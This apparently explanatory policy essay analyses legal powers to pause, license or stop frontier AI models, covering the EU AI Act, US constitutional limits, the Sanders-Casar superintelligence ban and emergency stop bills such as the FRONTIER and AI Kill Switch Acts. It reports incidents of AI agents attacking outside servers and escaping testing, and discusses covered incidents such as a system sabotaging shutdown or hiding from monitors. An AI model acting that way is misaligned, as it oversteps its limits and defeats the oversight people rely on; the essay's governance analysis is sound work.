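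*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Restriction limits how the developer offers the model, withdrawal takes it off the market, and recall also reaches copies that customers already have. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not attach that condition to restriction, withdrawal or recall, even though they are more drastic.

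Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue". If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A developer that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

Urgent cases can move faster. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows interim measures when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. The Commission can then keep a model off the market if the evidence at first sight points to an infringement (a prima facie finding). Article 93 does not mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission has gone further than the act allows.

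The developer's right to be heard depends on the measure. For requests under Article 93, the AI Act applies a safeguard from the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). In proceedings that could end in a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents behind them, some only through outside lawyers and experts. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked for stronger rights of defence when the rules were in draft.

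The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, most of them to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They did not change the text of Article 93, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026.

So far the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. On 11 September, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, a spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Bloomberg reported in early December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, but the Commission had announced no restriction,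 withdrawal or recall.

The investigation has also raised doubts about how early the Commission can act. Some lawyers think the act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission cannot apply the rules to a model in testing until after an escape, which a licence for internal use would try to prevent.

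### Capture, politics and scarce experts

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Frontier AI is prone to it because a few companies employ most of the people who understand the models. Khan expects industry influence to last longest in the benchmarks. Whoever decides how to measure self-improving AI also decides what counts as dangerous. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop that measure with AI developers and rely on figures the developers supply.

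Khan's remedies for capture include published methods, outside validation and cooling-off periods for staff who move between the agency and the companies. With only about five frontier developers to examine, government employees could also do the evaluations themselves, so the assessors would not depend on the companies for fees. These measures would reduce capture but not end it. A captured authority could be worse than none, because the developer would get its way in both cases, but official approval would also give its judgement credibility it had not earned.

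A president might also put political pressure on a licensing authority, either to release a model for strategic reasons or to hold back the model of a company that is out of favour. Fixed terms offer limited protection. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, years before Hanson's term ended. Supporters of licensing can answer that presidents already have this influence, as the export directive against Anthropic and the delay of GPT-5.6 showed, and that written criteria and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce it. This answer is stronger for unfair refusals than for unsafe approvals, because a company that loses a licence will sue, but there may be nobody with legal standing to challenge a release.

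The shortage of experts is already visible in Brussels, where the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the main constraint at that level to be the cost of people whom industry can pay more, not computing power. Agencies can borrow some expertise. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September. A licence also leaves most of the testing to the developer, so the agency mainly needs people who can find flaws in a safety case. If it has too few of them, the queue of applications grows, and so does the pressure to approve models without reviewing them properly.

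Incumbents may welcome a licence because they can afford one. Khan compares the cost of evaluations and audits to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. A high legal threshold for licensing would spare small companies, and public funding of evaluations would remove much of the cost. Neither measure helps developers of open-weight models, who have to prove more before release because they cannot promise to withdraw a model later. A strict authority could therefore protect companies that sell access through an API from their open-weight rivals, even if it were impartial.

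### What the American Constitution allows

In the United States, a developer could challenge a licensing law as a restriction on speech. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not model weights, which instruct a machine and do not communicate ideas between people. They rely on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program. The courts treated its source code as protected expression but did not extend that protection to object code, the version a machine runs. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

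If the First Amendment does apply, a licensing requirement is an administrative prior restraint, which means that people need official permission before they speak. Courts accept such a scheme if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. This last condition conflicts with the main attraction of approval regulation, which is that the developer must prove safety. Congress could still make the developer submit evidence of safety, but the agency might have to defend its refusal in court with evidence of danger. An agency short of staff would also take a legal risk if it left a model waiting indefinitely, because its decisions must be prompt.

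These safeguards are unnecessary if a court finds the scheme content-neutral, meaning that it regulates what software does regardless of the ideas it expresses. Mark and Scher point out that courts have often upheld rules on dangerous software, including software for making untraceable guns. A test of whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon is harder to call content-neutral, because the result depends on what the model writes. If a court found the test content-based, the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think it could meet this standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either was about to attack the United States.

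Restricting research would be much harder. A law that classified AI findings as secret would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to show that publication threatened "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a district court did block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI. The attacks of 2026 give the government more evidence to show a judge, but hacking a few organisations does far less harm than a hydrogen bomb would.

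One way around this problem is to control how people use research and leave publication alone. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes vetoes over the military use of AI research, which universities and funders could set up without new government powers. A committee could block the transfer or deployment of research only if the case met a condition set in advance, such as a credible plan for military use or a violation of international law. Those affected could appeal, and rules against retaliation would protect people who refused to take part. The closest precedent is the institutional review board, which must approve federally funded research on human subjects before it begins.

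Sahoo and colleagues' design is more persuasive than the mathematics they offer for it. In their model, responsibility is spread over *n* actors, and the share that anyone can enforce is α^(*n*−1)/*n*, where α is the probability that each further actor coordinates. With their default values, α = 0.95 and *n* = 6, the share is about 13%. For a system with a veto, they set it at 100%. They therefore assume the improvement, and a committee that never used its veto would also score 100%. They acknowledge that hostile actors could capture such a committee. Their proposal does not deal with licences for frontier models, but triggers fixed in advance would give a licensing authority the clear standards that courts look for.

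No existing agency could create such a licence by itself. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that approval regulation needs a new statute. They consider the slow pace of agency rulemaking the largest legal obstacle to approval regulation. They also advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because the constitutional right to due process may apply once a company has a claim to a licence.

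## The case for the legislature

A licensing authority would get its powers from a statute, so in the United States even licensing would require Congress to act. Supporters of legislative control want elected representatives to stay involved after they create the agency. Legislatures ordinarily decide which burdens the public should bear, and a decision about a pause is a choice of that kind. An industry-wide pause would delay treatments for people who are ill now, reduce the value of pension funds that hold AI shares and put some people out of work. Continuing development exposes everyone to the risk of a catastrophe, including people who gain little from AI.

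Experts can estimate the burdens, but their expertise does not settle how much danger the public should accept. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the government could require each company to keep its "existential risk" below 1% a month. If three companies each ran at that limit for 17 months, the combined chance of AI permanently taking control from humanity would be about 40%. In the group's own example, 40% is roughly the best the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China. An evaluator may be able to judge whether a company is under the limit, but engineers have no better claim than voters to decide whether the limit should be 1% or 0.001%.

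Members of Congress vote on the record and can lose their seats over the result. They can also compensate people who lose from a pause, and repeal it if it proves a mistake. OpenAI accepts the principle of democratic accountability in its blueprint for federal law. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a March bill published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes a 2023 open letter that opposed delegating such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". This accountability is limited because people in other countries would share the danger but cannot vote in congressional elections.

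### Starting a pause and ending one

A legislature can enact a pause itself, set the conditions under which an agency may impose one, or decide whether a pause continues past a fixed date. Elected representatives have the best claim to decide on extensions, because by then investigators have had weeks to work and the costs of the pause are growing. Congress is poorly equipped to enact a pause in an emergency, when it would have to judge technical evidence within days, but it can set conditions for an agency in calmer times.

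The default also matters when a pause reaches its end date. Suppose an agency halts large training runs for 90 days and Congress cannot agree on whether to extend the pause. If Congress must vote to extend it, training resumes on day 91, but if Congress must vote to end it, training stays halted for as long as the deadlock lasts.

Two of Sanders's bills let different bodies decide when a pause ends. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), the formal text of the March bill, would halt construction until Congress enacts safeguards against the dangers of AI, so only another law could end the moratorium. His later bill to ban superintelligence would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has its staff and rules in place, which gives the executive much of the control over the end date. A president who opposed the pause could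 rush out weak rules to end it, and a Senate that supported it could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

### The Sanders and Casar ban

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity.

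Three weeks earlier, a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later wording excludes systems that only equal human performance, but it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an ordinary adult or a leading expert. A model could outperform an ordinary adult well before it outperforms a leading expert.

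The scope of the temporary pause is easier to measure. It would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment, so the pause would lead into a licensing system.

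The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. This could be the more consequential ban because it might cover models people already use, such as chatbots that can write a convincing lie. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, so much would depend on how the department interpreted these terms.

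The penalties are far heavier than those in the state laws, which cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry, and companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property linked to a violation. The sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

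Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Neither had left committee by November, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

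### Writing the limit into law or leaving it to an agency

A direct ban takes the decision to pause away from an executive that may not want to make it. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", using the word to mean AI in general, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If Congress only allowed his officials to suspend dangerous models, as the FRONTIER Act would, they might never do it. A statutory pause can begin on enactment, without an official first having to find a danger. The executive would still control enforcement, because federal prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal cases.

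Numerical thresholds in a statute also go out of date. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Developers could therefore build the equivalent of a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations after about two years at the slowest rate, or in under seven months at the fastest. The Sanders and Casar bill would have the department's secretary adjust the threshold annually, which might be enough at the slowest rate but not at the fastest. A threshold that only Congress could change would be even riskier.

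An agency is also better suited to measures short of a halt. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Officials would adjust the shares as tests showed how fast the models were improving. Congress could write the initial percentages into law, but it could hardly revise them every few months.

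The Sanders and Casar plan therefore still relies partly on delegation. Congress would make the two decisions that give the plan its democratic appeal, forbidding superintelligence and stopping development for now. A department that does not yet exist would decide nearly everything after that, and the plan's practical success would depend on it.

### Whether the executive can already slow development

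In September Trump wrote that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The AI Futures Project, which favours restrictions that Trump opposes, similarly argues that the government could require companies to pace frontier development now, "with essentially no further preparation". In the simplest version of this proposal, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. The group does not identify a legal basis for such an order. It mentions the Defense Production Act as a way to control the supply of computing power, and concedes that some of its proposals may need congressional approval.

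*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how that act might work. The president can use it to make companies accept national defence contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. The government might claim so much computing power for its own AI project that private companies would have too little left for frontier training.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post wrote that no existing statute explicitly mentions training runs or caps on AI abilities, and that the most likely substitutes are a poor fit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings that involve foreign interests during a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorise tariffs, which makes another novel use harder to defend. The commenter added that the Defense Production Act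 exists to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres do less would run counter to its purpose.

Existing law probably doesn't give the president the power to order a safety pause. Before using the Defense Production Act to control the general civilian market in a material, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. That finding fits a case where the government wants chips for its own use, but not one where it wants them left idle because training is dangerous. The June export directive shows that existing law can restrict who uses an American model, but not that it can stop an American company from training one in the United States.

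Another reader objected that the executive had pressured Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 regardless of the statutes. This is fair as a prediction of what a president could get away with, but it also strengthens the case for a statute, because a pause that rests on informal pressure has no public conditions and ends whenever the president loses interest.

### Speed and obstruction in Congress

The reader who doubted the executive's powers also doubted Congress, and estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, counting committee work, funding, recruitment and 12 to 24 months of rulemaking. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for AI that fully automates software engineering fall between 2027 and 2030, so the rule could arrive too late.

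Congress can move much faster after a shock. It voted to authorise military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the president signed the measure four days later. The Sarbanes-Oxley accounting reforms became law about eight months after Enron went bankrupt. A pause that takes effect on enactment also avoids the rulemaking and recruitment that account for much of the four-to-six-year estimate.

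Laws written in a hurry can last longer than anyone planned. The 2001 authorisation had no end date, and presidents were still relying on it two decades later. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Progress, warns that a backlash over AI could cause a similar rush and produce poorly reasoned measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

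Congress has mostly done nothing without a shock. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that it could not impose a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no AI measure ready for a vote. Roll Call found no bill with a critical mass of support.

Senate Democrats sought unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board, which would have 45 days' access to models before their release. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill at once, without debate or a recorded vote, as long as no senator objects. Senators use it mainly for uncontroversial business. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, stopped the bill by objecting.

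After an objection, the majority leader can still bring the bill to the floor in the ordinary way, but that can take days of scarce floor time and usually requires 60 votes to end debate. If the leader does not want to spend that time, one senator's objection is enough in practice to block the bill. Cruz also chairs the Commerce Committee, which has the Senate version of the superintelligence ban, and a chair can hold up a bill by not scheduling a vote.

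While no pause is in force, all these obstacles favour developers, because they can proceed with their models unless Congress acts. If Congress enacted a pause without an end date, the same obstacles would help keep it in place. A determined minority could block its repeal even after most members had concluded that it was no longer needed.

### What governments may lose by waiting

Congress may lose the ability to act if it delays. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to advanced AI development, makes this argument about governments in general. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres that governments could monitor. Running the finished model takes only a few chips, so it is much easier to prevent a dangerous model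 from being created than to stop people from using it afterwards.

Barnett identifies 15 developments that would weaken a government's position and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Two make training cheaper: continued progress in algorithms, and new methods that need much less computing power or make models more capable by running them for longer. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can survive and copy themselves without human help. Some of the other ten developments are political. For instance, as businesses and armed forces come to depend on AI, a halt becomes more disruptive and AI companies gain more influence over the decision.

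Deleting a dangerous model would not restore the situation that existed before it was trained. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government.

Barnett does not say when the window will close. He argues that there are no clear points of no return, so governments may recognise one only after passing it. That makes the warning hard to test, and a legislator could use it to demand action in any year. But he recommends much less than a halt. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and fund technology that can distinguish training from ordinary use. Most of these measures would be useful even if the window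 stayed open for decades.

A legislature can also vote before an emergency. It could adopt the monitoring measures now and give an agency standby power to pause development. The statute would set the triggers and the maximum length, and any extension would need another vote. The agency could then act quickly on authority the legislature had already granted. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone, which suggests a rough upper limit for a first pause without an international agreement. IFP also supports some preparation now, although it considers the effects of automating AI research poorly understood.

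A standby power would allow a faster response, but Congress would have to describe in advance a danger nobody has yet seen. A narrow trigger could leave the agency unable to respond to something unexpected, while a broad one would be easier for a president to abuse.

### Congress or the state legislatures

Congress can also prevent state legislatures from acting by preempting, or overriding, state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted some state AI laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on their use or deployment. Under that wording, a state could not have paused training but might still have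 been able to restrict a release.

Trahan's office argued that the transparency and auditing standards in the California, New York and Illinois laws belong at the federal level, with state attorneys general still able to enforce them. The argument for one national rule is stronger than usual for a pause, because a developer can move a training run to another state. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". He described state lawmakers as a backstop while Congress stalls, and the record supports him, since three states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has passed none.

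Whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules determines how many legislatures can pause AI development. Under a ceiling, only Congress could impose a pause, and states could not act even if Congress failed to agree. Under a floor, any state could go further than Congress, but this has its own democratic drawback, because a pause enacted in California could affect users across the country who have no vote there.

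Trahan has since moved towards a federal minimum that states can exceed. In November she was reworking the FRONTIER Act, her later bill with Obernolte, so that it would displace only state laws less stringent than the bill itself, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

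Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the elections on 3 November. From January 2027 they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

Democrats will now choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Hakeem Jeffries is set to replace Johnson as Speaker, and Cruz's party will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. The superintelligence ban could get the hearings and votes that Republicans had no reason to give it. Sanders and Casar had urged Democrats to make the ban a top priority if they won Congress, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers, wants an AI pause to be on the Democratic agenda from "day 1".

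The other obstacles remain despite the new majorities. Cruz, or any other senator, can still refuse unanimous consent. The Democrats are four votes short of the 60 usually needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass. Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI. Jeffries has declined to rule out a select panel, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. Investigations and hearings look more likely in 2027 than a federal pause.

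The election results may matter sooner in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. Many of their candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance, which is different from promising to pause frontier AI. But legislatures that want to go further now have more governors likely to sign their bills, so it matters more whether Congress lets states exceed federal standards.

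## Emergency stop powers in the American bills of 2026

Four federal proposals from 2026 would create a power to stop a dangerous AI model. Two are House bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third, and Anthropic has drafted a fourth and shared it with a few congressional offices. Under all four, a developer can proceed with a model unless somebody acts to stop it. The proposals differ mainly on who must be convinced before a stop begins and whether the stop ends if officials then do nothing.

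| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts the process** | The commerce secretary, with or without an evaluator's warning | The homeland security secretary | The federal government | The Commerce Department, by asking a court |
| **Who decides** | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary | Unsettled: the government or a federal court | A federal judge in Washington, D.C. |
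| **Trigger** | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a loss of control | A model that the government judges unsafe | A foreseeable, imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| **Duration** | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No time limit | Unsettled | Depends on the judge's order |
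| **Review** | A hearing at Commerce, then the courts after a final order | Reconsideration by the secretary; a federal appeals court | A challenge in federal court | Appeal to a higher court |
| **Legislature's role** | Receives notice within three days; no vote | Receives a report; no vote | None reported | None reported |
| **Penalty for defying a stop** | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Up to $20 million a day | None reported | Contempt of court |

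None of the four bills was close to passing at the start of December. Lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on what final legislation should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The two House bills and the superintelligence ban will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them.

### The commerce secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act

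Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drew the FRONTIER Act from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's reworked version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

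Section 8 of the bill's July text lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. An order can cover the whole model or only particular users or purposes, or it can last only as long as a specified safeguard is missing. It takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

The order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models that the developer trains largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model. It also binds anyone who knows of the order and helps the developer break it, which could include a cloud company that keeps the model running.

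The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is defined more loosely than its name suggests. It means a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or damage. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant. Courts interpret statutes for themselves, so the secretary could lose on this point even with good evidence about the model.

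The bill creates an under secretary for AI security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license evaluators. The commerce secretary appoints this official and must consult them before finding that a risk exists, but can make the finding even if they disagree. This avoids adding a veto point but lets a politician overrule the department's main expert.

Outside evaluators have a similar role. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must retain a licensed evaluator. If the evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. The secretary must consider the referral but has no duty to issue an order and no deadline for deciding.

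An evaluator can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives it a reason not to keep quiet to please its client. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain an evaluator. For roughly the first 18 months, therefore, the secretary might have to rely on companies' incident reports and the government's own tests.

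The emergency power would not cover some dangerous models. The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the under secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling at the rates Barnett cites, developers could soon build equally capable models below the threshold.

### From the first order to day 135

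The secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of danger. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. Suppose the secretary does so, and the developer asks for a hearing at the last possible moment:

- **Day 0:** The developer receives the provisional order and must comply.
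- **Day 3:** Congress must have a copy by now.
- **Day 10:** The developer requests an expedited hearing.
- **Day 40:** The secretary must have held the hearing and decided. The department has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
- **Day 45:** The provisional order lapses, so the secretary must have issued a final order by this point, with a written finding.
- **Day 135:** The final order lapses, at the latest, unless the secretary has renewed it.

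Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. The bill does not limit the number of renewals. Keeping a model suspended for a full year would take a final order and three renewals, so the secretary would have to justify the stop in writing four times. The secretary must lift an order early if the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the risk has passed. A developer can apply to have an order lifted early and must get an answer within 14 days.

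The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and must first decide the case if the developer has asked for a hearing. If that decision has not been made by day 45, the stop ends. The secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts, so a missed deadline could free a model from the stop even if everyone in the department considers it dangerous.

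Developers can tighten the timetable by asking for a hearing, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the secretary decides the hearing. If a developer asked for a hearing on day 1 and got a decision on day 31, the order would lapse on day 38 unless a final order had replaced it. The department also risks a lapse at each renewal. If it forgets to renew on day 135, it needs materially different facts to start again.

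In the first weeks, before the secretary issues a final order, no judge can review or suspend a provisional order, except to hear a claim that section 8, or the secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can set it aside if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

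A secretary could exploit this gap by suspending a disfavoured company's model for up to 45 days and then letting the order lapse. Without a final order, the company would have no ordinary way to challenge the suspension in court. The public might not find out, because the secretary has to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The company could still argue that the order punished it for its speech, and courts usually require very clear wording before they accept that a statute blocks a constitutional claim. But the bill's exception is so narrow that a judge would first have to decide whether the bill blocks this one.

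Congress would learn of the abuse but could not end it quickly. It would receive a copy of each order, notice when the order ends and a report twice a year. Extensions would not need its approval, and it would have to pass a new law to lift an order or impose one itself.

### How the bill binds the president

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls section 8 the exclusive means for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The text expressly includes the president. A stop ordered on those grounds without using section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

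This would protect companies from improvised orders, but only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the order. The government could still restrict a model on another ground, such as keeping American technology from a foreign rival. The June export directive might survive if officials defended it on that ground.

Exclusivity also means that no one else could order a stop if the commerce secretary did nothing. An intelligence agency with alarming evidence could only pass it on. The president could replace the secretary with someone more willing, so the White House would keep its influence over the decision. The clause prevents the president from stopping a model directly, but does little to prevent a president from using a compliant secretary to keep it running.

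### A shutdown after the damage

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by California Democrat Ted Lieu, would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from large AI systems to maintain the technical ability to stop them, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. The homeland security secretary, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, could then order a company to use these controls. The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to maintain such controls and relies on their being able to stop when ordered.

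The secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which do not require any damage, are a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

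Requiring an incident gives the secretary something concrete to prove but rules out purely preventive stops. If tests showed that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the secretary could stop it only after an incident. The bill works better against a system that misbehaves in stages, because an early incident, such as hiding from a monitor, may come weeks before serious harm.

Once an order is in force, delay favours the government. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but its petition does not suspend the order and counts as refused if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the order. The order has no expiry date, and Lieu's bill sets no conditions under which the secretary must lift it, so the stop could outlast the danger because nobody acts to end it.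 Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a stop lapses if the department neglects it.

An emergency stop could still fail because the order comes too late or the company contests it. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but it may not recognise the incident quickly. OpenAI took about two months to work out what unauthorised traffic from its own agents meant. The secretary must also consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, which takes time, although neither can block the order. The list of things a company must be able to stop omits training, so a company might contest an order to halt training.

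The most serious gap is in a compliance clause. The law does not count a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A shutdown control that fails when the secretary needs it is plausibly such a defect, so the company could take four weeks to repair it while the model kept running, and face no penalty.

### Would the testing exclusion cover OpenAI's incident?

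Lieu's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. Without the exclusion, a company could trigger a shutdown order by running a successful test. But a company whose model escaped from a test might also cite the exclusion in its defence.

OpenAI could argue that the agents which attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a structured test. It could not easily rely on the exclusion for red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a "controlled environment", because an agent that has broken into another company's servers is no longer in one. It could instead rely on the exclusion for "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which need not take place in a controlled environment.

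The government would have the better argument. The exclusion makes sense for misbehaviour that testers provoke and contain, but this attack reached Hugging Face's servers, which OpenAI did not control. Officials would still have to show that the attack met the definition of an incident. Loss of control is the most likely category because it requires no minimum damage, but the system must have pursued a goal that nobody intended. OpenAI could dispute that too if the agents used forbidden means to pursue the goal it had given them.

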